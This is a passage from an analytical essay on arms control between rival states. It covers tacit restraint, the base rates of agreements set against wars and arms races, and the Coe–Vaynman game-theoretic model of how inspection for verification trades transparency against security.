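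Unwritten restraint also saves the cost of inspectors. Burr's documents include a 1960 American report which estimated that monitoring one uranium enrichment plant would take nearly 370 people, and cited an estimate of 13,000 for a worldwide system. Proposals for a verified halt in the production of bomb material failed in the 1960s, partly because the Soviet Union was behind and did not want to lock in its inferiority. Under "mutual example", Khrushchev could choose his own figure for Soviet production.

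The same looseness makes these arrangements easy to leave. In August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first explosion two days later. A party withdrawing from the ABM or INF treaty had to give six months' notice, which gave the other side time to adjust its plans or try to change the first one's mind.

Without a written text, it may be unclear what a limit covers. In October 1959, during the testing moratorium, Eisenhower approved experiments with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT. McDonnell thinks they at least violated the spirit of the moratorium, but the American and Soviet governments had never defined a "test". People who dislike a limit will use such gaps. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes nuclear-weapons establishments that pushed hard from the start to resume testing.

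It is less clear that a signed agreement would have saved the moratorium. The obstacle to a permanent ban was inspecting for underground tests, and an agreement without inspections would have left American officials just as worried about secret ones. The treaty that succeeded in 1963 was narrower and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from a distance. Written rules seem to help most with disputes about what they mean, and least with fear of secret violations.

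### Telling restraint from other reasons not to arm

States fail to build weapons all the time, for reasons that have nothing to do with their rivals. They may not want the weapon, or lack the money, or be unable to make it work. To count as tacit restraint, a case should offer three kinds of evidence:

- **a signal:** one side told or showed the other that it was holding back;
- **conditionality:** at least one side's restraint depended on what the other did;
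- **a response to defection:** when one side broke the limit, or seemed to, the other changed its behaviour.

The response to defection is a hard test to apply, because researchers can observe it only when restraint breaks down or appears to. A moratorium that both sides kept for ever would fail the test because neither side defected. In such cases, researchers can look at plans instead. If a government kept a test site ready and its papers say that it would resume testing if the rival did, that is reasonable evidence that its restraint depended on the rival's.

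The coder then has to consider the other explanations. Budget requests, prototypes and military plans can show whether a state wanted the weapon. If the state cut all its programs at once, lack of money is the more likely cause, and if its prototypes kept failing, technical difficulty is. The timing of the restraint can also help identify its cause. The United States announced in July 1992 that it would make no more bomb material, and the other four major nuclear powers followed during the 1990s by announcing or observing a halt. But as Burr notes, American plutonium production had already stopped in 1988, mainly for environmental reasons, including contaminated reactor sites. A coder who dated the restraint from 1988 would wrongly attribute that earlier shutdown to diplomacy.

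| Case | Signal | Conditionality | Response to defection | Rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Public declarations | Explicit on the Soviet side | United States resumed within two weeks | Both had just tested heavily | Include |
| Production cutbacks, 1964 | Private messages, joint timing | Weak: each chose its own cut | None known | American surplus | Doubtful |
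| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Public offer and reply | Invited, but not required | Slow and partial | Weapons had lost their purpose | Include, with a note |
| Anglo-French navies, 1847–51 | None found | None found | More building after 1860 | Cost | Exclude |

Another coder could reasonably classify the middle two rows differently. Bush announced his cuts without waiting for a Soviet answer, so on a strict reading they were one-sided disarmament that the Soviet Union chose to imitate. I include them here because each government publicly tied its later steps to the other's.

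### How much the count would change

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed eight treaties on missiles, bombers and missile defences. Counting the moratorium and the 1991 initiatives would raise the total to ten, an increase of 25 per cent. A lenient coder would also add the 1964 cutbacks and the 1990s halts in producing bomb material and in nuclear testing, bringing the total to 13, more than 60 per cent above the original eight.

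Both percentages are too high for arms control in general, because the eight treaties leave out hotlines, test bans and many other measures. If a fuller list for the same two countries had 20 written agreements, two to five unwritten cases would add 10 to 25 per cent. They would add 1 or 2 per cent to Vaynman's total of about 225.

Counting unwritten restraint has a different effect on the time spent under a limit. None of the eight treaties was in force between the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 and October 1972, a gap of a little over 23 years. The moratorium covers about an eighth of that gap, and adding the four-year American programme of 1964 would bring the share to almost 30 per cent. The 1991 initiatives cover none of it, because they came when treaties were already in force.

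Adding cases of unwritten restraint changes the success rate least when the unit counted is the arms race. The Soviet–American race on Huntington's list already has written limits, so more cases from it would not change the rate. If a coder accepted the Anglo-French naval race as a case of restraint, the rate would rise by one race in 13, or about 8 percentage points. The missing cases that matter most for this measure are therefore in races that produced no treaty, and these are mostly older and less studied than the Cold War.

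Nobody has a complete list of unwritten restraints, and it is doubtful that anyone could make one. No register records unsigned agreements, and the best evidence tends to be in private papers such as Khrushchev's message, which governments may release only after decades or not at all. There is also no limit to the weapons that states could have built but didn't, so a researcher has to decide in advance which absences are worth investigating. Start and end dates are uncertain even for well-known cases.

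The studies that consider unwritten restraint are small. *To Arms Control or Not* lists informal restraint as a category for a fuller study, but codes only whether rivals negotiated. McDonnell counts an "overt or tacit" agreement as a success if both powers are abiding by it, but he examines only three episodes, all nuclear and all involving the United States. Vaynman argues that states confident of each other's incentives can restrain themselves informally, and that they turn to written agreements when they become less sure. If she is right, the pairs with the steadiest restraint may have left the fewest documents.

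## Calculating how often rivals limit their arms

Written agreements are the only form of mutual restraint with a nearly complete list, so any estimate of how often rivals limit their arms has to start from them. States have signed one roughly every year and a half since the eighteenth century. Of the twelve arms races on Huntington's list that had finished, three ended in an agreement. The yearly rate is based on more than a hundred agreements and changes little from one list to another, but the rate per race is based on only twelve races, so reclassifying one changes it by about eight percentage points.

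### Agreements and wars per year

Each yearly rate is a total divided by the number of years covered. The table assumes that Vaynman's list runs to 2025. If the list ended in 2015, her rate would be 0.74 instead of 0.72.

| List | Count | Years covered | Per year | One every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaynman's agreements | about 225 | 1713–2025 (313 years) | 0.72 | 17 months |
| AMC Data agreements | 128 | 1817–2021 (205 years) | 0.62 | 19 months |
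| Interstate wars | 95 | 1816–2007 (192 years) | 0.49 | 24 months |

The list of wars comes from the Correlates of War Project, which counts a conflict between states as a war if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The First World War is one entry, even though many states fought in it.

By these figures, agreements are about 45 per cent more frequent than wars on Vaynman's list and about 26 per cent more frequent on the Uppsala one. Her statement that arms control is only somewhat more common than interstate war therefore holds, but her rate includes a century that the war data leave out, when states seem to have signed few arms agreements. Huntington mentions a French and English promise of 1787 not to enlarge their navies, and an Austrian proposal of 1766 for mutual cuts that Frederick the Great rejected. If all 225 agreements dated from 1816 to 2007, there would be 1.17 a year, or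 2.4 for every war. The true ratio for those years is between 1.45 and 2.4, probably nearer 2.4. The dataset in Vaynman's dissertation covers the same years as the war data, so counting the agreements in it would give the ratio.

The ratio of agreements to wars also varies a lot by period. Coe and Vaynman say that most agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. If "most" means only just over half, states signed about 113 of the 225 agreements in those fifty years, or 2.3 a year. They fought about 35 wars in the same period, or 0.7 a year. That leaves a little over 0.4 agreements a year for all the other years, almost the same as the rate of wars.

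The two counts are also not independent, because a large war can add several agreements to the list when the victors impose limits on the losers.

### A rate for pairs of rivals

Calculating a rate per rival dyad-year requires knowing how many years pairs of states spent as rivals and how many agreements they signed in those years. No published source seems to give both. The *CBM Dataset Manual* lists 173 or 290 rivalries, depending on which list is used, but rivalries vary widely in length, so these counts don't give the total number of years.

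Assuming that the 173 rivalries lasted 40 years on average, they covered 6,920 rival dyad-years. If each of the 128 agreements in AMC Data came from one pair of rivals, the rate would be 128 ÷ 6,920, or 1.8 per cent a year. It would be 1.1 per cent with 290 rivalries of the same average length, and 3.7 per cent if the 173 rivalries averaged only 20 years. Excluding the many agreements that were not between rivals would lower all three figures, and counting a treaty once for each rival pair that joined it would raise them. A plausible guess is one or two signings per hundred rival dyad-years.

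The calculation needs no assumed length for a single pair, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia). From 1946 to 2026 there are 81 dyad-years, if one treats the two as rivals throughout, though they were hardly enemies in the 1990s. They signed eight treaties on missiles, bombers and missile defences, two of them in 1972, so they signed at least one in 7 of the 81 years, or 8.6 per cent. At least one was in force throughout the period from October 1972 to February 2026, about two-thirds of the 81 years.

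This is probably close to the highest rate any long rivalry has reached. A forecaster who applied it to two regional powers that have never negotiated over arms, for example, would predict far too many treaties.

### How Huntington's races ended

Huntington thought an arms race could end in war, in a formal or informal agreement, or in victory for one side when its rival gives up. The 1987 reprint has a table of endings, which its editor credits to Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. The table below compares those endings with the article's own account.

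| Race | How it ended | Closed by agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| France–England, naval, 1840–1866 | France stopped challenging Britain's lead | No |
| France–Germany, land, 1874–1894 | Tensions eased and both build-ups slowed | No |
| England against France and Russia, naval, 1884–1904 | Britain kept its lead until alignments changed | No |
| Argentina–Chile, naval, 1890–1902 | May Pacts of 1902 | Yes |
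| England–Germany, naval, 1898–1912 | Talks failed, but Germany accepted an inferior ratio | No |
| France–Germany, land, 1911–1914 | First World War | No |
| England–United States, naval, 1916–1930 | Washington Treaty of 1922, London Treaty of 1930 | Yes |
| Japan–United States, naval, 1916–1922 | Washington Treaty of 1922 | Yes |
| France–Germany, land, 1934–1939 | Second World War | No |
| Soviet Union–Germany, land, 1934–1941 | Second World War | No |
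| Germany–England, air, 1934–1939 | Second World War | No |
| United States–Japan, naval, 1934–1941 | Second World War | No |
| Soviet Union–United States, nuclear, from 1946 | Still running in 1987 | Not counted |

Five races ended in war, three ended in agreement, and four petered out. A note in the reprint gives the last group as five, but this looks like a mistake, because the table lists only four, and those four lasted exactly 20 years on average, which is the average given in the note.

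An arms race that dies down can leave a stable balance. After France gave up in the 1860s, the British and French navies returned to a ratio of about three to two. From 1865 to 1884 their yearly budgets barely changed, except during a British crisis in 1876–77. Britain usually spent about £10 million a year and France about £7 million. For land forces, the balance could be costlier. *Land Armaments in Europe, 1860-1914* describes the build-up of 1887–93 as ending in a fairly stable balance, with armies at a higher level of readiness than before.

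#### Argentina and Chile, 1902

Argentina and Chile both claimed parts of the southern Andes and Patagonia, and from the late 1880s each ordered warships slightly better than the other's last purchase. Their presidents agreed in 1899 to restrict further arms spending, but the boundary dispute worsened two years later and both sides resumed preparing for war. In August 1901 the Chilean president told the American minister that Chile could not bear the burden of its armaments and must either use them or reduce them. Argentina was under similar strain. Britain mediated, and in 1902 the two countries signed the May Pacts, which limited both navies and sent the remaining boundary questions to arbitration. Both governments then sold or cancelled warships they had on order.

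This is a clear case of an arms race ended by a limit on the weapons at issue. The reprint's table is wrong to call it the world's first naval arms control agreement, because Britain and the United States had limited their warships on the Great Lakes in 1817. The limit between Argentina and Chile lasted only five years, and by 1911 both had ordered dreadnoughts, Argentina chiefly in response to Brazil.

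#### The United States and Japan, 1922

According to the encyclopedia entry *arms race*, President Wilson said that the American building programme would stop once the powers agreed on limits. They agreed under his successor, in the Washington Treaty of 1922, which capped battleships as part of a wider settlement that also ended the alliance between Britain and Japan. Huntington writes that the treaty "restricted" races that were still "incipient", so it may have stopped this one before it was fully under way. Japan rejected the lower limit it had accepted in 1934, so the treaty counts as a success only if twelve years of restraint is enough. The American and Japanese navies appear again on the list, with a race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

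#### Britain and the United States, 1930

The Washington Treaty stopped these two countries competing in battleships, and they competed in cruisers instead until the London Treaty of 1930 limited those too. The treaties clearly limited what the two navies were building, but it is less clear that the countries were enemies. Both navies planned for war with each other, but by the late 1920s hardly anyone in either government expected such a war. A coder who counts only races between rivals could therefore exclude this one.

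### Three cases in twelve

Three of twelve is 25 per cent. Jeremy Stone, who edited the 1987 reprint, published the same figure and took it as evidence that a negotiated end to the Soviet–American arms race was possible. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty ten months later.

Twelve cases can't fix a rate precisely. The usual way to show the uncertainty is a 95 per cent interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that could easily have produced the observed result. The textbook formula gives 25 per cent plus or minus 24.5 points, but it works badly with few cases. For one success in twelve it would give a lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of cases and *z* as 1.96, its midpoint is

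(*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

and the distance from the midpoint to either end is

*z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For three races in twelve, the midpoint is 31.1 per cent and each end of the interval is 22.2 percentage points away, so the interval runs from about 9 to 53 per cent. The data are compatible with agreements ending anywhere from about one race in ten to one in two.

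The next table shows what happens to the rate when a coder makes a different but defensible choice.

| Coding choice | Count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the list of outcomes | 3 of 12 | 25% | 9–53% |
| Drop Britain–United States as not a rivalry | 2 of 11 | 18% | 5–48% |
| Count the Anglo-German ratio of 1912 as an informal agreement | 4 of 12 | 33% | 14–61% |
| Add the Soviet–American race as closed by agreement | 4 of 13 | 31% | 13–58% |
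| Add the Soviet–American race as closed by the Soviet collapse | 3 of 13 | 23% | 8–50% |
| Count only races that did not resume within 20 years | 1 of 12 | 8% | 1–35% |

Dropping Argentina and Chile has the same effect as dropping Britain and the United States. The historian Paul Kennedy lists the same races without war except Argentina and Chile, which Downs and colleagues say he omits because he concentrates on major powers. Counting only races that avoided war, as Downs and colleagues did for their examples, changes the rate much more. Of the seven such races that have finished, three ended by agreement, or 43 per cent. A government in the middle of a race can't use that figure, because it can't know yet whether war will come.

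In the most generous row, the Anglo-German race counts as a success because Admiral Tirpitz, who led the German build-up, accepted Britain's ratio of 16 capital ships to 10. No document recorded this, and the two countries were at war two years later. The strictest row requires lasting peace between the two rivals. Only Britain and the United States qualify, and their restraint probably came more from good relations than from the treaty. Huntington's own standard, which falls between these, counts a disarmament agreement as successful if it stays in force for at least five years. All three cases meet it, although Argentina and Chile only just do.

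The list may also be biased toward famous races. Historians remember races that ended in a great war or a landmark treaty, and Argentina–Chile, the only race on the list without a great power, may be included because of its treaty. If ten forgotten races had faded without an agreement, counting them would lower the rate to 3 of 22, or 14 per cent.

Longer races offer more chances to agree, so another way to use the list is to count years of racing. The twelve races lasted 139 years in total, so agreements ended them at a rate of 3 ÷ 139, or 2.2 per cent a year. If that rate applied to a race that did not end in any other way, the chance of an agreement within ten years would be about 20 per cent. War ended races at a rate of 3.6 per cent a year, but only within their first seven years. Of the six races that lasted longer, two ended by agreement and four gradually ended without one. Huntington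 also thought war was most likely in the opening phase. The Anglo-German race weakens this pattern, since it would count as a long race that ended in war if he had dated its end to 1914 instead of 1912.

### Matching races with agreements

These calculations are illustrative and based on one scholar's list. No published study appears to match a dataset of arms races with a dataset of agreements, case by case. The closest is the Rochester thesis *Arms control agreements*, but it starts from treaties, so it can't show what share of build-ups led to a treaty.

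It did find that treaties limiting arms tended to appear when military spending was lower than it was when treaties on the conduct of war appeared, and that relations between states were relatively calm before and after them. This suggests that many limits on arms come between races, when the pressure to build is weakest. If so, dividing all agreements by the number of races would greatly overstate how often a race leads to a limit.

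A proper match would need four steps. For each of the 71 races that Gibler and colleagues list, a researcher would:

- look for an agreement between the same two states during the race or within a few years of its end;
- check that it limited the kind of arms in which they were racing;
- record whether arming then slowed;
- compare the result with years in which the same pair was not racing.

Without the last step, a researcher couldn't tell whether races make agreements more or less likely. The rate would also depend on whether the denominator was bursts of spending or contests. If only three of the 71 bursts had ended by agreement, the rate would be 4 per cent of bursts, not of contests.

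### Money under a limit

New START gives a fairly clean example of how to estimate the share of world military spending under agreed limits. According to SIPRI, the United States and Russia together spent $1,144 billion on their militaries in 2025. If a tenth of that went to the long-range nuclear forces that the treaty limited, the treaty covered about $114 billion, or 4 per cent of world military spending. If only a twentieth did, it covered 2 per cent. Since the treaty expired, it has covered none. Limits in other agreements, such as those on forces in Sinai, would probably add little to the total.

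### Clusters

The Wilson interval assumes that the cases are independent, but they are not. The Washington Treaty helped to close two of the three successful races, and the United States took part in both races. Four of the five wars were parts of the Second World War. If a coder treats the interwar naval competition as one contest and Germany's three races of the 1930s as another, there are nine cases with two agreements. The rate hardly changes, at 22 per cent with an interval of 6 to 55 per cent, but it rests on even less evidence.

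The successes also cluster in time. Three of the six races that ended between 1902 and 1930 ended by agreement, but none of the earlier races or the four later ones did.

Agreements also cluster in a few pairs of rivals. Washington and Moscow make up one of the 173 rivalries, or about 0.6 per cent, but their eight treaties are equal in number to 6 per cent of the Uppsala list, even without their hotline agreements and test limits. In a rate per race, those eight treaties count once at most. Argentina and Chile's two agreements, one of which failed within two years, also belong to a single race. Dividing the number of treaties by the number of races could therefore give a figure above 100 per cent even if fewer than half of the races had a treaty.

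### Limits that move the competition

Huntington argued that disarmament agreements usually take one kind of weapon out of the competition and direct the rivals' effort "into other channels", so they seldom reduce arms overall. He also thought that agreements were easier to reach when their subject mattered less to the balance of power. For example, when the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships in 1922, many people, especially in the United States, considered them past their peak. If he is right, agreements are most common where they restrain rivals least, and a rate that counts every agreement equally will make rivals look more restrained than they are.

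The coding of the British–German race of the 1930s depends on which question the coder asks. In 1935 the two countries agreed on the relative size of their fleets, which their diplomats had failed to do before 1914. Huntington argues that they could agree because aircraft had replaced ships as the decisive weapon between them. The naval agreement lasted until April 1939, but throughout that time the two countries raced to build bombers and fighters, and the race ended in war. A coder who asks whether an agreement ended the race must answer no, but one who asks whether the racing states signed any arms agreement must answer yes. By that looser test, 5 of the 13 races on the list qualify, including the Soviet–American one. That is 38 per cent, with an interval of 18 to 64 per cent.

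Limits on numbers can also push rivals towards better weapons. The 1972 American–Soviet agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried, and both sides kept adding warheads. This kind of shift didn't much worry Huntington, who believed that races in quality were less likely than races in quantity to end in war. The editor of the 1987 reprint disagreed, partly because modern missiles leave so little time for warning that a war might begin without anyone wanting it. A "yes" in the data used to calculate a base rate may therefore mean either that arming slowed or that it shifted to something the agreement didn't limit.

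### Rates that change over time

Using a single average assumes that the chance of an agreement stays the same from one decade to the next. That assumption fails badly for the agreements with verified compliance in AMC Data. The database has 31 between 1959 and 2015, an average of 5.4 a decade, but 17 of them date from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. If states signed agreements at random at that average rate, a decade with none would happen about once in 230 decades, and a decade with 17 would be even rarer.

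The choice of period therefore matters as much as the choice of list. Verified agreements averaged 0.54 a year over the 57 years, but 0.1 a year in the 2000s and 2010s. A forecaster who expects the next decade to resemble those two should use the lower rate. The long average is more reasonable for one who thinks the politics of the 1990s could return, though it doesn't describe any decade particularly well.

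The Alva Myrdal Centre charts treaty withdrawals as a running total, which can never fall. To find out whether states have become more willing to leave treaties, a researcher would divide each year's withdrawals by the number of commitments in force that year.

### The rates side by side

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Rate | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements per year, Vaynman | 225 agreements | 313 years | 0.72 a year | Long-run pace of arms diplomacy, broadly defined |
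| Agreements per year, AMC Data | 128 agreements | 205 years | 0.62 a year | Check on the longer list |
| Interstate wars per year | 95 wars | 192 years | 0.49 a year | Yardstick for another infrequent event |
| Verified agreements per year | 31 agreements | 57 years | 0.54 a year (0.1 since 2000) | Pace of agreements with inspections; depends heavily on the period |
| Agreements per rival dyad-year | 128 agreements, as if each joined one rival pair | 6,920, assuming 40-year rivalries | about 1.8% | Order of magnitude only |
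| Years with a new American–Soviet or American–Russian missile treaty | 7 years | 81 years | 8.6% | Upper end for a single rivalry |
| Years with such a treaty in force | about 53 years | about 81 years | 66% | How long one rivalry lived under some limit |
| Races closed by agreement | 3 races | 12 finished races | 25% (9–53%) | Rough starting point for a known arms race |
| Races with any arms agreement | 5 races | 13 races | 38% (18–64%) | Chance of a partial limit, possibly on another weapon |
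| Closing agreements per year of racing | 3 agreements | 139 race-years | 2.2% a year | Forecasts with a deadline |
| Military spending under New START, 2025 | $114 billion, assuming a tenth of both budgets | $2,887 billion | about 4% | How much arming escapes limits |

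## Why monitoring can prevent a deal: the Coe–Vaynman model

Only three of the twelve finished races on Huntington's list ended in an agreement to limit arms, which is odd if such limits save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors may learn too much. In their mathematical model, two states bargain over whether one of them will arm. The other can watch it with spies and satellites or, if the first state agrees, with inspectors. If the problem, which they call the *transparency–security trade-off*, is severe enough in the model, no agreement can satisfy both states.

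### The rules of the game

State A fears that state B will arm. The two are dividing something valuable, such as disputed territory, which is worth 1 in every period, and the periods continue without end. In each period:

- A either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share;
- B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection also means conflict;
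- if B accepts, it can secretly invest in arms at a cost of *k*, with a chance λ of success;
- before the next period, A may receive a signal that B invested.

If the investment succeeds, everyone knows at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is τc when B is closed and A relies on its own intelligence, and τo when B is open and cooperates.

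"Conflict" covers any costly response by A, including invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and a matching build-up, so an arms race and a war are the same kind of outcome in the model.

The discount factor δ is the weight given to the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10, in total. The table gives the other symbols, slightly simplified from the original, and the values for an invented example.

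| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment succeeds | 0.2 |
| *k* | Cost of investing for one period | 0.1 |
| τc | Chance that A detects a failed investment while B is closed | 0.4 |
| *T* | Total value to be divided, 1 ÷ (1 − δ) | 10 |
| *a*, *b* | What A and B each get without a deal | 5.5 and 3.5 |
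| *n* | What B gets once it is newly armed | 8 |
| *S* | Surplus from a deal, *T* − *a* − *b* | 1 |

### What happens without a deal

Without a deal, B stays closed and invests in arms, and A may respond with conflict (Proposition 1). A will tolerate the arming only if peace leaves enough for both sides (Coe and Vaynman give the exact condition in an online appendix). In the example, A can get 5.5 by fighting now, and B can expect about 4.79 from trying to arm in every period until it succeeds. Peace would have to provide both amounts, 10.29 in total, but B's repeated investments would leave only 9.64. A therefore fights, leaving A with 5.5 and B with 3.5.

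B stays closed because openness would give A an advantage in the conflict. It isn't trying to hide its arming, which A already expects.

### A deal without inspectors

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A rewards it with better offers. If A catches B cheating, both go back to what they would do without a deal. By Proposition 2, a closed deal, which relies only on A's own intelligence, exists if and only if

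δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*n* − *b*) − *k*

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating for one period. Investing costs B *k* and, with probability λ, improves its position from *b* to *n*. That improvement is discounted by δ because it comes in the next period. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. *S* is the largest reward A can offer, because A would do better without a deal than by giving up more. B loses the reward if its investment succeeds, which has probability λ, or if the investment fails and A detects it, which has probability τc(1 − λ).

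In the example, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.5 − 0.1 = 0.71. The threatened loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τc), which reaches 0.71 when τc is about 0.74. A detects only 40 per cent of failed attempts (τc = 0.4), so the threatened loss is 0.47, which is less than the temptation, and no closed deal exists.

More generally, a closed deal is possible if and only if A's own monitoring is good enough relative to B's temptation (Corollary 1). Coe and Vaynman call the minimum quality required the *transparency requirement*. The next table shows how changing one figure in the example affects this requirement.

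| Change | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Arming costs B 0.2 a period instead of 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Being armed is worth 7.5 to B instead of 8 | 0.61 |
| Investment succeeds 15 per cent of the time instead of 20 | 0.49 |
| Conflict leaves A with 5.25 instead of 5.5 | 0.54 |

In the last row, a deal is easier when war would be worse for A. Avoiding a worse war leaves a larger surplus to share, so A can offer B a larger reward for good behaviour.

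The amount of monitoring needed also depends on a state's technology and on how low the limit is. Coe and Vaynman reason that a state with advanced nuclear technology needs closer monitoring, because a secret weapons effort would succeed sooner. They also expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon would affect the balance much more when nobody is supposed to have any.

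When a deal exists, the state that might cheat gets most of the benefit. If A detected 80 per cent of failed attempts, it would have to leave B with at least 4.44 out of 10 to deter B from cheating. B would gain at least 0.94 compared with conflict, and A at most 0.06.

### A deal with inspectors

If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can open itself to inspections. This *open deal* raises detection from τc to τo, but it may also change what A and B would get from a conflict, to *a*′ and *b*′. In the example, opening raises A's value and lowers B's by the same amount, *s*(τo − 0.4), where *s* is how much militarily useful information comes with each gain in detection. If inspections raise detection from 0.4 to 0.9 and *s* is 1, A's value from conflict rises by 0.5, from 5.5 to 6.

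B can now break the deal in two ways, so Proposition 3 has two conditions. The first way is to arm secretly while the inspectors remain. To prevent this covert cheating, an open deal must satisfy the same inequality as a closed deal, with τo in place of τc. If openness makes fighting more attractive to A than the no-deal outcome, *a*′ and *b*′ also replace *a* and *b*.

B can also expel the inspectors and then arm. A sees this immediately, but can no longer attack while B is exposed. The condition that rules out this overt cheating, and also rules out an attack by A, is

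1 + δ*a*′ − *k* + δ[λ*n* + (1 − λ)*b*] ≤ *T*

The 1 is the value of the current period, in which B has already accepted A's offer. The *a*′ is multiplied by δ because A can't attack until the period after B opens. The remaining terms are B's payoff if it closes and arms. It pays *k*, and next period it has *n* if it succeeds and *b* if it doesn't. If the sum exceeds *T*, there is not enough value to keep both A and B in the deal.

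Under the deal, B could expel the inspectors and arm, which would be worth the equivalent of 4.29 to it. A must therefore leave B at least that much, so A can get no more than 5.71 from any deal. If inspections raise A's value from fighting above 5.71, A will attack instead of keeping its promise, so B won't let the inspectors in. This upper limit on openness is the *security requirement*.

| *s* | Least detection that keeps B honest | Most detection B can safely allow | Open deal? |
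|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Barely |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.61 | No |

Once *s* rises above about 0.54, no inspections are workable. At *s* = 1, inspections good enough to catch B would raise A's value from conflict to 5.95, while inspections safe for B would detect at most 61 per cent of failed attempts. In general, where no closed deal exists, an open one exists if and only if the lowest level of detection that keeps B honest is no higher than the highest level B can safely allow (Corollary 3).

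The minimum detection needed also rises with *s*, even though being caught becomes worse for B. A higher *s* raises A's value from fighting, and A won't accept a deal worth less than that, so it can offer B less. B's payoff from arming successfully is still 8, so B gains more by breaking the deal.

### Why a harmless inspection always works

Under Corollary 2, if opening up to inspections does not affect either side's prospects in a conflict, a deal is always possible and the inspections never have to be perfect. This holds however tempting cheating is, which is surprising because one would expect a state on the verge of a decisive weapon to be impossible to hold to a deal.

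Coe and Vaynman compare cheating on a deal with having no deal. Suppose B can arm quickly and A can respond only slowly. Without a deal, B arms, and A knows it but responds slowly. If B cheats on a deal with perfect monitoring, A finds out at once and responds just as slowly. A is therefore no worse off militarily for having signed, and if B complies, both save the cost of an arms race.

The argument depends on an assumption about timing. If being armed were worth 9.5 to B in the example instead of 8, B would gain 0.98 from one period of cheating. Even with perfect detection, B would risk losing only 0.9, so no deal would hold. This is because a deal gives B one attempt to arm, with a 20 per cent chance of success, before A can react. Without a deal, A would have attacked before B had that chance.

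Coe and Vaynman exclude this problem by assuming that periods are short, so that *k* and λ are small and B can't get far before A responds. With periods a quarter as long, λ would be about 0.05, *k* 0.025 and δ about 0.974. If the total value stays at 10, a deal then needs a detection probability of only about 0.24 per period, even with a prize of 9.5. So the corollary applies to weapons that take many such periods to build. If B could finish a weapon before A could react, a harmless inspection might not be enough.

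### What makes the trade-off severe

The severity of this problem depends on the weapon and on the state that has it. A weapon that is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to civilian goods requires more intrusive inspections for the same chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Turning the material into weapons is a small activity that could happen at many military bases and pass for ordinary explosives testing. Verifying the second ban would therefore require inspectors to see much more of a state's military.

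What else the inspectors would see depends on the state. If civilian firms own the plants and a free press already reports on the economy and the armed forces, a visit reveals little. If the army owns them and also protects the government from its own people, the same visit may expose the quality of the army's other weapons, or dissent among the officers. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases.

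Sometimes the information that inspectors need is itself sensitive. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an article on new technology in arms control, gives the example of a treaty that requires states to list the locations of their bases. Inspectors need the list to verify compliance, but in a war the other side could use it to choose targets. The article treats this kind of trade-off as one that no improvement in inspection methods can remove.

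The model gives a reason not to pool all weapons when calculating a base rate. It predicts very different rates of agreement for weapons that a rival can count from outside and weapons that it could count only by inspecting a factory. Huntington's three successes were all naval, which fits the prediction, though three cases are too few to prove anything.

### Checking the assumptions

#### Known payoffs

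Apart from B's secret investments, both states know everything in the game, including how much an inspection would give away. Real governments often disagree about that. Suppose A believes that *s* is 0.2 and asks for inspections that detect 80 per cent of failed attempts, while B believes that *s* is 1. A thinks the inspections are safe for B, but B thinks they would raise A's value from conflict to 5.9, above the 5.71 at which A would rather fight, so B refuses. A thinks an honest B would have accepted, so it takes the refusal as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman find a misunderstanding of this kind between the United States and Iraq before 2003, but one can't arise in their model.

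#### No false alarms

In the model, A may miss cheating but never gets a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman write that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the nature of their results, though a high one would make a deal harder to sustain. In the example, even a low rate can rule out a deal. If an honest B sets off an alarm in 1 per cent of periods and every alarm leads to conflict, the chance of detection needed for a closed deal rises from 0.74 to 0.84. At 2 per cent it rises to 0.94, and above about 2.6 per cent no deal is possible. This is because false alarms shorten the expected life of the deal and reduce B's reward for staying honest. In practice, governments usually ask for an explanation before they retaliate, which would reduce the effect.

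O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, modelled false alarms directly. In his game the observing state doesn't know how strongly the other wants to cheat, and it has to decide whether the evidence justifies an accusation. He compared two systems:

| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "guilty" signal if the other side cheats | 0.30 | 0.76 |
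| Chance of a "guilty" signal if it complies | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the other side cheats | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Chance that it cheated, given a "guilty" signal | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Observer's expected payoff | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The improved system is better in every technical respect and deters most cheating. But the observer knows that few states would dare to cheat under such a good system, so a "guilty" signal is less convincing than one from the old system. Half of the improved system's "guilty" signals are false. A government that demanded unambiguous evidence would reject the better system, and O'Neill criticizes Reagan administration officials for demanding such evidence.

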